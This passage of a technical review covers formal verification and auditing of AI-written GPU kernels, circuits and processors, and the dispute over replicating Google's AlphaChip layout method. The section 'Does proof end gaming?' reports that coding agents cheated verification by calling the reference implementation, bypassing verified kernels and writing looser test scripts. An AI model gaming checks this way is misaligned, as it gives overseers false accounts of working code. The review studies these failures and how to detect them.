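Writing such proofs by hand is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to prove properties of kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench Level 1. One agent added preconditions and memory permissions to each kernel, and the VerCors verifier checked them. For kernels that passed, ProofWright then tried to prove that the output matched the PyTorch reference.

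| Outcome | Kernels out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Safe and equivalent to the reference | 14 |
| Safe, without a full proof of equivalence | 60 |
| No proof because the solver was unstable | 17 |
| No proof because the agent failed | 9 |

The agents proved a total of 74 kernels safe, which here means memory-safe and free of data races. The 14 kernels they fully proved all do simple work in which each thread computes one output, such as multiplying every entry of a matrix by the same number. The agents had no full equivalence proof for any kernel that combines many inputs into one output, as matrix multiplication does.

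An unstable solver can succeed or fail because of changes that shouldn't matter. The proof of one correct kernel failed until the researchers removed two terms from a long sum. They later proved the full version by manually restricting which facts the solver could consider.

The agent also needed a lot of guidance. With no documentation or examples, it proved none of the kernels safe. It proved 13 with documentation and ten worked examples, and 74 after it compiled its own guide from earlier successes, which people reviewed. The average kernel took about three minutes.

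The agent wrote the preconditions itself, and some of them fix details such as 256 threads per block. The safety proof for a kernel with that precondition covers only launches with 256 threads per block.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, avoided annotations by comparing an optimised kernel directly with a simple one. Their tool, Volta, runs both with symbols in place of numbers and checks whether the resulting formulas are equal. For softmax on four numbers, the simple kernel's first output is

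e^*x*₁ / (e^*x*₁ + e^*x*₂ + e^*x*₃ + e^*x*₄).

A common optimised version subtracts the largest input, *M*, from every input to keep the numbers manageable. That multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−*M*), which cancels, so the two kernels are equivalent.

Volta checked the formulas for every kernel in the trial, including matrix multiplications and the attention operation used in language models, in under three minutes. It also rejected three kernels from a well-known Nvidia tutorial because they had data races. Those kernels relied on groups of threads staying in step, which Nvidia's processors no longer guarantee.

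Volta works only when all sizes are known in advance, and it can't handle kernels whose steps depend on the data, such as sorting kernels. It also compares only the first block of threads, on the assumption that the others behave the same way, so a kernel that gave correct results in the first block and wrong ones in the second would pass. Volta could check every block, but Driscoll and colleagues warn that this might take too much computation for very large models.

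### Writing the kernel and its proof together

Kuiper is a programming language for graphics processors in which the programmer writes a kernel and its proof together. The software checks the proof, then translates the kernel into CUDA. Martínez and Sorensen used it to produce verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote almost all of the code, while a person planned the work, reviewed it and decided what to accept.

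The agents first got a kernel to pass KernelBench's tests, then wrote its specification and proof. When a proof failed, the verifier identified the step it couldn't confirm, which is more useful than a test result that shows only that the answer is wrong. Shared components also saved work. After the agents verified one loss function (a measure of a model's error), three more took about 60 lines each.

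This result is much broader than ProofWright's 14 equivalence proofs, but Kuiper's agents could choose simple kernels that were easier to prove, whereas ProofWright had to prove whatever kernel it was given. Most of the Kuiper agents' kernels are also slower than hand-tuned code. A few technical lemmas remain unproved, as does the short code that runs on the main processor and calls the kernels.

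### What "approximate" leaves out

Most of Kuiper's proofs establish only approximate correctness. Their specifications, including those for all the matrix multiplications, require only that the calculation would be right if computers never rounded. For simple operations such as ReLU, the specification requires the exact floating-point result. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 such exact specifications, although the table in their appendix marks 22.

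These specifications set no limit on the error, so "approximate" doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is close. In single precision, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't store the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0 instead of 1. Every step is algebraically correct, so the calculation still meets a specification that ignores rounding.

This affected one of the 100 tasks. The textbook matrix kernel described in the section on audits, which differed from PyTorch by 53.5, meets its approximate specification, as does the version that tracks lost digits and differs by about 0.03. KernelBench's test revealed this difference in accuracy, which the proof couldn't detect.

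Ignoring rounding makes sense because fast kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit. Volta also treats its inputs as real numbers, and ProofWright's library mostly uses whole or real numbers. A proof with a useful error limit would have to account for the rounding at each step, which Kuiper's approximation method isn't designed to do.

### Circuits with proofs in Lean

*CKTFORMALIZER* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to circuits. Its agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, describes a circuit in Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs. Lean rejects some common mistakes immediately, such as adding an 8-bit signal to a 16-bit one. Other software then translates the description into SystemVerilog, an extended form of Verilog.

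In a trial on 30 small circuit problems, the model wrote an implementation, a specification and a proof that the two were equivalent. Lean accepted 16 proofs when the model had to write everything in one attempt, and 19 when it could work step by step and see what remained to be proved. With only 30 problems, a difference of three could easily be chance.

These proofs cover the Lean description, but an error in translating it to SystemVerilog could still produce a faulty circuit. Xiong and colleagues therefore also compared the translated circuits with reference designs, using a SAT-based equivalence check with induction. These checks can be inconclusive, especially for circuits with a lot of memory.

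The mathematical model also leaves out circuits with several clocks, and resets that take effect between clock ticks. In a separate, larger test, one design whose specification called for such a reset failed simulation, with 44 mismatches in 436 samples. A proof in this model couldn't have covered that requirement.

Using Lean may also lower the share of circuits that pass simulation. On 156 problems from the same benchmark, 83% of the agent's circuits passed, compared with 94% when the same model wrote SystemVerilog directly.

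### Does proof end gaming?

Chatterjee and colleagues write of ProofWright that "we will never verify a program that is incorrect". This is true only if "incorrect" means "breaks its formal specification" and the verifier has no bugs.

Within those limits, proof stops some forms of gaming. A program can't pass by storing the answers to ten test lists, because the specification covers every list. Proof also rules out the kind of rare-input trap described in the section on audits.

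But a loophole in the specification survives a perfect proof. The sorting routine from the first section shows how easily this can happen.

| Specification | A wrong program that meets it |
|---|---|
| If the list's length is below zero, the output is in order | Any program |
| The output is in order | One that always returns an empty list |
| The output is in order and contains the same values as the input | One that drops repeats |
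| The output is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None that finishes |

The first specification rules out nothing, because no list meets its precondition. The second would accept a program that always returns an empty list, which is how GenProg passed its tests. If the proof covers only runs that finish, a program that sleeps forever would meet even the last specification.

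The *ProofWright* paper may contain a real example of a wrong specification. A correct formula for ReLU is (*x* + |*x*|)/2. One printed kernel omits the brackets and computes *x* + |*x*|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for an input of 2. The postcondition printed above it has the same mistake. This may only be a typing error in the paper, but a verifier would accept the kernel as printed because it satisfies the postcondition.

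Some requirements aren't in the specification. Kuiper's specifications, for example, describe a kernel's output but don't limit how much memory the kernel copies or how long it runs.

Agents can also avoid the proof. Early in the Kuiper work, they repeatedly submitted programs that just called the PyTorch reference, or connecting code that bypassed the verified kernel. Some wrote their own test scripts with looser tolerances. Martínez and Sorensen banned these tricks in writing and required the agents to use KernelBench's own test function. They sometimes had another agent look for suspicious solutions, and a person made the final decision. This took a substantial part of the agents' and reviewers' time.

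### Whether models write faithful specifications

If a model writes both the design and its specification, a proof shows only that the two agree. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about *assertions*, short statements of how a circuit should behave. A proof tool may accept an assertion that has valid syntax but expresses the wrong requirement, or refers to the wrong signal or clock cycle.

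The trials give encouraging but weak evidence on how often models get specifications right. Martínez and Sorensen say weak specifications were uncommon when the instructions stressed verification, but they give no count. Chatterjee and colleagues checked by hand that the final postconditions for their 14 proved kernels matched the intended functions, but those functions were simple, and a faithful specification for such a function may be a single line.

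The Lean trial is harder to interpret. When the model wrote everything in one attempt, Lean accepted 16 proofs but only 15 of the 30 designs passed simulation, so at least one design with an accepted proof failed simulation. Its specification may have been wrong. But 21 designs passed the equivalence check against the reference, so at least six of those failed simulation, and the simulation set-up may have caused some of the failures.

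None of these trials reports what share of the model-written specifications was wrong. Experts could measure this by writing their own specifications, hiding them from the model, and testing whether the model's versions accept and reject the same designs.

### Checking the specification and the tools

People can often review a specification even when the design is too long to read. The postcondition for matrix multiplication fits on one line, while a fast kernel may run to hundreds. Kuiper's agents had instructions to reuse existing specifications where possible, so that one review could cover many kernels. A specification is harder to review when it is long, as it would be for a processor.

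Tests can also find faults in a specification. Chatterjee and colleagues ran more than 200 tests to compare their mathematical definitions with PyTorch's functions. To guard against empty specifications, they checked that the preconditions weren't obviously impossible to meet. Another method is to plant faults in a correct design and see whether the specification rejects the faulty versions. Martínez and Sorensen also suggest generating several specifications independently and comparing them, although similar models may make the same mistakes.

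Bugs in the proof software are a separate danger. Lean addresses this with a *kernel*, a small core program (unrelated to GPU kernels) that rechecks every completed proof. The check doesn't depend on how an agent found the proof, so the agent can use any method. SAT solvers can similarly record their reasoning for a separate, simpler program to check. Kuiper relies on its solver's verdict, the software that translates GPU kernels into CUDA, and Nvidia's compiler.

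Proof languages often have a command that accepts a step without proof, which is useful for unfinished work. An independent checker is little help if the agent can add its own assumptions and nobody looks for them. Martínez and Sorensen scanned the agents' finished code for *admit*, which is Kuiper's version of the command, and for similar commands.

When an AI is only improving an existing design, engineers can use the old design as the reference instead of writing a new specification. Equivalence checking then shows whether the new version behaves the same way, but it doesn't catch mistakes carried over from the original. A circuit written from an English description has no such reference unless someone builds one.

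## Audits and case studies of AI-written circuits and processors

Real chips with public source code can supply the trusted reference that equivalence checking needs. Tiny Tapeout is an educational programme that manufactures small open-source circuits submitted by researchers and engineers. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) used these circuits to audit RTL written by language models.

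In each task, a model receives a project's code with one module (a self-contained part of a circuit) removed and must write the missing part. The initial pool was 1,572 projects. Dropping incomplete projects and near-duplicates left 3,062 tasks, and a final check of the proof software, described below, left 1,114. The average task has 118 lines of code, compared with 17 in VerilogEval, a widely used set of short circuit problems.

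### Circuits that passed the tests but not the proof

Ghorab and colleagues first tested code from three models with the tests that each project's developers had written, and 95% to 97% of the code that compiled passed. They then tried to prove each new module equivalent to the original. The table shows the four best of the 11 open models in the full audit.

| Model | Compiled | Proved equivalent | Proved, as a share of compiled |
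|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 86.8% | 23.4% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% | 25% |

The last column is the right comparison for the 95% to 97%, since both count only code that compiled. Once code had compiled, passing the tests gave almost no further information.

The median project's tests exercised only about 67% of the circuit, a coverage figure that combines lines, branches, signals and other parts. The tests also checked very few results, with a median of one assertion per project. A test that runs part of a circuit without checking the result can't find a fault there. Only about 26% of projects had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage.

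Counting assertions is a rough measure, because one assertion inside a loop can check thousands of values. Coverage is limited too, because no single coverage figure can establish that verification is complete, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

### Why an unproved circuit may still be right

The models had no written specification and had to work out each module's purpose from the surrounding code. Sometimes more than one design would serve that purpose. In one example from *NotSoTiny 26 07*, the July 2026 release of the benchmark, the missing module takes a number from 0 to 255 and switches its output on for a proportional share of the time, a common way to dim a light. The original module adds the number to a running total and switches on whenever the total overflows. For an input of 128, its output alternates between on and off every clock cycle. A counter that stays on for 128 cycles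 and off for the next 128 would dim a light just as well, but an equivalence check would reject it.

The proof software can also fail on a correct module. Before the audit, Ghorab and colleagues tested whether it could prove each original module equivalent to itself. It failed on 64% of the modules, and they kept only the remaining 1,114 tasks. A correct module with a different internal structure can be harder to prove than an exact copy, so the software may also have failed to prove some correct answers to those tasks.

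Ghorab and colleagues warn that their proof, which is bounded at 30 clock cycles, may miss bugs that appear only after a longer run. The table could therefore overstate the share of usable modules as well as understate it. Many of the failed modules were partly right. The four models in the table reproduced an average of 58% to 67% of each module's separately checked pieces.

### Scores for newer models

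The audited models date from 2025 or earlier. The July 2026 release has 1,146 tasks from newer chips, but its description includes no model scores, so evidence on newer models must come from other tests.

NVIDIA's *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* reports RTL coding scores of 86.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 81.7% for GPT-5.4 and 76.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *VeriTrace* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 156 problems in the second version of VerilogEval, while the same model scored 81.4% in a simpler setup. One problem's testbench didn't match its description, and the researchers had to correct the mismatch first.

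Models have improved at writing small circuits. But VerilogEval gives them a written description and checks their answers with a testbench, so its scores don't show how a 2026 model would do on NotSoTiny. Some newer benchmarks use the stricter check of equivalence to a reference. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026), for example, uses it for many of its tasks.

### Unfinished designs and oversized ones

In *GRADE-RTL*, Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues (2026) ran less demanding checks before the proof to find out where designs go wrong. They gave nine models written specifications for ten open-source designs, including encryption circuits, a memory block and a small processor. Each model had up to three attempts at each design and received a short description of the error after a failure. The table shows the result counts for all 90 pairs of model and design.

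| Check | Failed here first | Still in |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs match the specification | 27 | 63 |
| Code compiles | 10 | 53 |
| Parts connect into one circuit | 17 | 36 |
| No placeholders or missing logic | 15 | 21 |
| Equivalent to the reference | 4 | 17 |

Only 17 of the 53 designs that compiled were proved equivalent. But 32 of the other 36 had already failed a simpler check, so an engineer could have rejected them without attempting a proof. The four failures in the last row may include correct designs, because Susan and colleagues count timeouts as failures.

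Claude solved seven of the ten designs, DeepSeek solved three, and no other model solved more than two. Each model had only one series of attempts at each design, so a repeat could change the ranking. The designs are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

Equivalent circuits can still differ greatly in quality. In one task, a controller that keeps a machine at a set value, Claude's version was equivalent to the reference but took up 5.7 times the area and used three times the power. A version by RTLCoder, a model specialised in circuits, was slightly smaller than the reference.

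### When a model also writes the tests

Most new designs have no finished original to compare with, so a natural shortcut is to ask the model to write tests as well. The design and the tests can then contain the same misreading, as can happen when a model writes the specification for its own design. Suppose a specification says that an alarm should sound after three errors, and its author means three in a row. A model that interprets this as three in total may write a circuit that keeps counting after a good reading. If the model also writes a test with a good reading between the errors, the test will require the alarm to sound, and the faulty circuit will pass.

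*AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measures how often circuits pass generated tests but are wrong. A language model writes test inputs and a Python program that behaves as the circuit should. Another model writes the Verilog and revises it until its outputs match the Python program's. The researchers then checked the accepted circuits against existing benchmarks.

With GPT-4 on a benchmark of 50 problems, 28.4% of the circuits that passed the generated tests were wrong. Tan and colleagues then gave the test writer the lines of the Python program that its tests had not run, and had it add tests until they covered at least 85% of the lines. The share of passing circuits that were wrong fell to 7.6%. On the other benchmarks, it fell from between 22% and 29% to less than 9%.

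Better coverage can't correct errors in the reference. On the same 50 problems, 6% of the Python programs were wrong, and a circuit that makes the same mistake as its reference program will pass, which could explain much of the remaining 7.6%. Using a second model may not have made the circuit very independent of the reference either, because Tan and colleagues name only one model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, for each set of results. Both are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

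A test can share an assumption with the design it checks, even when the assumption is documented. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a circuit built by an AI research agent that works only if each block of data takes exactly eight clock cycles to load. The circuit matched a Python reference bit for bit, but the testbench always loads data in eight cycles, so the match does not show how the circuit behaves when loading takes seven or nine. The agent had recorded the eight-cycle requirement in its notes, so an engineer could check whether the rest of the system meets it.

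### Comparing circuits from different models

Another approach is to have several models write the same circuit and check whether their versions behave alike. In *NoTB*, Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected five circuits for each of 70 tasks from each of four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They grouped the circuits that behaved alike and measured how often the largest group was correct when it included circuits from all four models.

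When circuits were grouped by their behavior on generated tests, the accuracy of the groups depended on which model wrote the tests. Groups were right 84% of the time with tests by the Google or OpenAI model, but only 43% of the time with tests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 43% is partly due to counting a group as right only if every circuit in it was right. For one data encoder, 16 correct circuits and four faulty ones ended up in the same group because none of Claude's test inputs revealed the difference.

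Alvanaki and colleagues then grouped the designs by proving that they behaved identically instead. All four models agreed on 19 of the 70 tasks, and the shared design was right on 18 of them, or 94.7%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 75% to 99%. In the remaining case, four separately developed models produced designs that provably behaved identically but failed the benchmark's tests. Agreement therefore makes a shared mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. The other 51 tasks (73%) still need ordinary verification.

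A proof tool can also check an assertion, such as "two devices never control the bus at once", without a full reference design. If the circuit's author also wrote the assertion, though, it may repeat the same misreading. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026), one model writes ten candidate circuits and a single set of assertions, which it uses to check and repair all ten. For the final evaluation, the researchers use the benchmarks' own testbenches and, for one benchmark, equivalence checking as well. These checks can still reveal an error shared by the circuits and the assertions.

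### A C program as the reference

Chip companies often write a design's intended behaviour as a C program before they write any RTL. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such programs to guide agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in designing arithmetic circuits for 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers. The C programs for the 16-bit circuits came from an established public library, and the researchers wrote the 8-bit ones by hand.

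The method works in four steps:

1. Software splits the C program into its functions.
2. An agent writes RTL for one function, starting with those that don't depend on others.
3. An equivalence checker compares the RTL with the C function and returns a counterexample if they differ.
4. An agent uses that counterexample to repair the RTL, for up to 20 rounds.

Li and colleagues tested whether counterexamples help agents write one module, which rescales numbers. Only 15% of first attempts were correct. With counterexamples, 19 of 20 runs ended in a correct module, compared with 11 of 20 without them. Splitting the work also helped with a 16-bit adder of about 1,130 lines. Agents never succeeded when they had to write and repair the whole design at once, but when they built it function by function, every part succeeded in at least 85% of runs.

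The agent also writes the part of the checker that connects the two versions, including the assumptions about their inputs and the number of clock cycles to wait for an answer. If that code assumed that inputs are never negative, for instance, the proof would miss any fault that occurs only with negative inputs.

The checker can also fail to examine part of a design. *VeriLadder* (2026), a collection of verified circuits for training models, leaves out 54 of 11,247 accepted designs because an earlier version of its equivalence checker had not compared wires that nothing drives. The 54 designs may still be correct.

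The circuits from FormalRTL were also larger and slower than engineers' versions. The 8-bit multiplier took up 37% more area and needed 85% more time per result. Li and colleagues present the generated circuits as a correct starting point that engineers can optimise.

### A processor from 219 words

Some agents now design whole processors. Verkor, a chip-design startup, gave its agent a 219-word list of requirements for a small processor that runs RISC-V, a public standard set of instructions. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that within 12 hours the agent produced several versions, from RTL through to the detailed layout a factory would need. The best version would run at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz target. These results come from design software, and Verkor has not reported manufacturing the processor.

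The agent wrote its own testbenches, but for the complete processor it also had an independent reference called Spike, a standard program that simulates what each RISC-V instruction should do. The agent ran test programs on both and compared their register contents and how they used memory.

The comparison revealed a bug early on. When a program jumps, the processor has already fetched the next instruction in line and must cancel it. The agent's processor carried it out anyway, so the third value it stored went into register 5, whereas Spike had stored a value in register 2. The agent traced the mismatch through the recorded signals to faulty cancelling logic.

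Krishna and colleagues name two of the test programs: MD5, which computes a kind of digital fingerprint, and CoreMark, a standard speed test. A processor could run both correctly and still have a fault that appears only with an unusual sequence of instructions. The models' training data may also have included public RISC-V processor designs, which would make this task easier than designing something new.

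Spike also can't show whether a processor is slow, because it defines the result of each instruction but not how many clock cycles the instruction should take. The requirements therefore set a maximum average of 1.5 cycles per instruction. At the same clock speed, a processor that averages two cycles would take a third longer to run the same program. Krishna and colleagues report that without this limit, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was significantly slower at handling branches and at passing results between instructions. With the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and met the target.

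### An accelerator with no standard simulator

Two months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) described a harder test in *Design Conductor 2.0*. They asked a new version of the agent to design a chip that runs TurboQuant, a Google algorithm that compresses the data a language model stores about text it has already processed. They knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, and there was no equivalent of Spike. Working from the published algorithm and a software version of it, the agent fitted a design to an FPGA in about 80 hours.

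The agent checked each module against a Python reference and the whole system against data recorded from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Simulation was so slow that the only test to include all 36 layers of the model used a context of 64 tokens. Krishna and colleagues say that more computing power would allow tests with longer contexts, such as 32,000 tokens. Until then, rounding errors that build up over a long text could go unnoticed.

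The outputs didn't match the reference exactly, because the chip saves space by using less precise numbers. The agent had to trace each mismatch to its cause and decide whether it was acceptable. Most were reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and space. One was a bug in a unit that calculates exponentials. The unit's formula was too inaccurate for some negative inputs, so the agent replaced it with a more accurate one. The check therefore relied partly on the agent's judgement. Krishna and colleagues say human review is now the main bottleneck.

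Two smaller designs show how much the value of random testing depends on the circuit. The agent tested an encryption circuit against a trusted library with about 100,000 random inputs. The circuit contains 160 copies of a 256-entry table and uses each copy once per input, so random inputs would try every entry of every copy about 390 times on average. A wrong entry would almost certainly show up.

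The other design adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers. The agent ran 918,000 tests, but there are 2^64 possible input pairs. Only about one random pair in 4 billion cancels exactly, so random tests would almost certainly miss a fault in that case. Finding such a fault depended on the special cases that the agent deliberately included.

### Testing candidates on a real chip

When simulation is slow, designers are tempted to judge designs on short runs. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) avoided this in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* by loading candidate processors onto an FPGA board. A person set the goals and approved the work, while agents wrote the RTL and ran the tests. The agents turned a very simple processor into one that can work on three instructions at once and out of order.

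One full test ran CoreMark 8,000 times. It took 3.9 hours in simulation but under 25 minutes on the FPGA board, including the time to convert the design. Repeating the test with the converted design took about half a minute.

The long test reversed one decision. An agent had changed how the processor predicts which instructions come next, and a short test of ten CoreMark runs showed an improvement. Over 8,000 runs, the changed processor needed 9.98% more clock cycles than the old one. It was 2.6% faster up to run 237 and about 10% slower from then on. At those rates, its total cycle count would have stayed below the old processor's until about run 300, so even a 200-run test would have favoured the worse design.

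The agents traced the slowdown to a part that decides whether an instruction must wait for earlier ones to finish writing to memory. After one kind of conflict, it stored a prediction that made the instruction always wait. The part updated this prediction only after a conflict, and waiting prevented conflicts, so the prediction never changed. The agents fixed this by clearing the prediction instead.

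Runs on the board measure long-run speed better than they check correctness. The board reports the number of clock cycles and a checksum of the results, so a fault that CoreMark doesn't trigger would go undetected. Itoh and Kadomoto therefore also compared each completed instruction in a set of directed tests with a Python model of the instruction set. Before accepting a final design, they required matching output from a full simulation and two separate runs on the board.

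## Independent replication: the dispute over Google's chip-layout method

A chip with correct logic can still be slow or power-hungry if its layout is poor. Layout quality is a matter of degree, so the only way to judge a layout method is to compare its results with those of other methods. In 2021 Google researchers reported that an AI method, later named AlphaChip, had produced layouts within hours that matched or beat those of human experts. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) have since tried twice to replicate that result, and Google disputes their findings.

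### Why layouts are slow to judge

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block contains large components called *macros*, mostly memory arrays, and up to millions of small logic gates called standard cells. *Macro placement* means choosing positions for the macros. Software then places the standard cells and routes the wires.

The quality of a layout becomes clear only after wiring. Two components can be close together and still need a long wire because other wires block the direct route, and long wires slow signals. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that started the dispute, reports that commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout.

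A search through thousands of layouts can't wait that long. AlphaChip therefore uses a *proxy score*, a cheap measure that stands in for the quality that matters:

proxy score = estimated wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

A lower score is better. To estimate wire length, software draws the smallest rectangle around each set of points that must be connected and adds the rectangle's width to its height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion estimates how crowded the wires will be, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ are weights. The score doesn't include timing.

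AlphaChip places macros one at a time on a grid and receives the score after the last one. Over many attempts, it learns which positions lead to better scores. It can also train on other blocks first, which is called *pre-training*.

### Google's evidence

Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then gave it up to six hours to lay out each of five blocks from Google's AI chip, the TPU. They compared its layouts with those made by a human team and by RePlAce, an academic program from UCSD. According to *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the preprint of the same work, the human team had refined its layouts over several weeks with feedback from commercial software.

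The table counts the blocks on which AlphaChip did better.

| Measure | Better than human team | Better than RePlAce |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness of the slowest signal | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total lateness of all late signals | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Power | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5, with one tie |
| Wire length | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The only consistent advantage was in how late the slowest signal arrived, which the proxy score doesn't measure. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argues that timing results are too noisy for five blocks to be convincing. If each comparison were a coin toss, five wins out of five would happen about 3% of the time, but the chance of seeing this on at least one measure is higher when several are compared.

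Google kept the TPU blocks private, so nobody outside the company could repeat the original test. It released code in 2022 but supplied two parts only as compiled programs, which outsiders couldn't read.

### The first replication

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at UCSD rebuilt the missing parts of Google's method and tested it on public designs (*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). Commercial software and *simulated annealing* both gave better results. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, repeatedly moves or swaps components at random and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

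The UCSD researchers also found a step that the *Nature* paper's methods section didn't mention. According to *Our Progress*, TILOS's project log, Google's code used starting positions from a commercial tool when it grouped the standard cells. In the first replication, this step reduced wire length by up to 10%. But Google later found no benefit on one TPU block, and UCSD's second study found none either. Omitting the step from the paper made the work harder to replicate, but the step probably doesn't explain AlphaChip's results.

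Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that UCSD hadn't tested the method described in *Nature*. They compared leaving out pre-training to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never trained on a game of Go. Cheng and colleagues had followed Google's guide to the code, which said training from scratch gave comparable or better results.

They then repeated the study with changes that addressed the objections. A journal accepted the new version, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

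| Google's objection | What UCSD did in the second study |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024 |
| 26 processes collecting experience, not 512, and 8 graphics processors, not 16 | Used 256 processes and 8 graphics processors |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the training length and repeated failed runs |
| Old 45 nm and 12 nm manufacturing technology | Added designs in 7 nm technology |
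| Rewrote parts of Google's code | Used Google's own program for the final proxy scores |

The objection about computing power still partly stands, because UCSD used only half of Google's resources. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Google researchers which found that more collection processes speed up training without improving the result. The same study recommends eight graphics processors, and Goldie and colleagues cite it as evidence that more processors give better layouts. But it tested no more than eight, so it can't show whether 16 would help.

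One check suggests that UCSD ran the software properly. On the only 7 nm design that Google has made public, UCSD's pre-trained model reached a proxy score of 0.761, compared with 0.787 in Google's published run (lower is better).

### Wire lengths in the second study

The three public designs are Ariane, a processor with 133 macros; BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220; and MemPool, with 324. After each method placed the macros, the same commercial software placed the standard cells and routed the wires. The table gives the total wire length in metres, with AlphaChip's figures taken from its best variant for each design.

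| Design | AlphaChip | Annealing | Academic (RePlAce) | Commercial (Cadence) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 4.65 | 3.98 | 5.13 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 33.2 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 112.5 | 115.2 | 113.3 | 102.9 | 107.6 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool, 7 nm | 27.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

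Cadence's software produced layouts with shorter wires than AlphaChip's in all six cases, and in three more at 12 nm. AlphaChip's layouts used less wire than the human designers' on Ariane, but more on the two larger designs.

Google was right that pre-training matters. On the 7 nm BlackParrot design, it cut AlphaChip's wire length from 11.4 metres to 8.9. On the 7 nm MemPool design, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained model produced a usable layout. But even with pre-training, AlphaChip didn't beat the other methods on either design.

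Goldie and colleagues also object to comparisons with commercial software that came out years after their method. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried the 2019 version of Cadence's software on the 7 nm Ariane. Its layout used 0.88 metres of wire, still less than the 1.01 metres in AlphaChip's.

The difference in wire length between AlphaChip and annealing is also larger than the variation between runs, at least on the 7 nm Ariane. All ten annealing runs used less wire than any of the nine AlphaChip runs without pre-training. Timing varied much more, with the total lateness of all late signals ranging from 60 to 355 nanoseconds across the same nine AlphaChip runs. This variation supports Markov's doubts about the timing results in *Nature*, but it also makes single timing results in the UCSD study weak evidence. Pre-trained AlphaChip had less total lateness than annealing in six of nine cases.

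AlphaChip also used far more computing. On the 45 nm BlackParrot design, the pre-trained version ran for 64 hours on eight graphics processors and several servers. Annealing took 11 hours on one server, and Cadence's software took about 20 minutes.

### Better proxy scores and longer wires

The results for the 7 nm MemPool show how a proxy score can mislead.

| Method | Proxy score (lower is better) | Wire length after routing |
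|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 1.063 | 27.2 m |
| Annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 m |
| Cadence | 1.541 | 23.3 m |
| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 m |
| Human | 1.614 | 24.6 m |

Of the five layouts, AlphaChip's had the best proxy score but the longest wires. Its score consists of 0.072 for estimated wire length, 0.585 for density and 0.406 for congestion, so wire length makes up only 7% of the total. The estimate was fairly accurate. Cadence's estimated wire length was 17% shorter than AlphaChip's, and its actual wire length after routing was about 15% shorter. But Cadence's layout was more tightly packed, and the penalties for density and congestion outweighed the benefit of shorter wires in its score. Those penalties are meant to prevent layouts that can't be wired, but the software was able to wire all five.

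On this design, AlphaChip's search optimized the score successfully, but the score was flawed. Goldie and colleagues say the score's weights probably need adjusting for older technology. Cheng and colleagues had already halved the density weight on a Google engineer's advice, and this example is at 7 nm, but other weights might still work better. Those weights might help annealing just as much, since annealing uses the same score and beat AlphaChip on it in six of nine cases.

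Cheng and colleagues also compared proxy scores with final results for 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often two measures rank a pair of layouts in the same order. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length, so the layout with the better proxy score had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. For total lateness, the correlation was 0.09, so the layout with the better proxy score was less late in about 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

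Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it covered one design and left out layouts with poor scores. The new version has the same limits. Leaving out poor layouts tends to lower a correlation, because a proxy usually separates terrible layouts from good ones. But by the end of a search the candidates are all fairly good, and the search has to use the proxy to choose among them.

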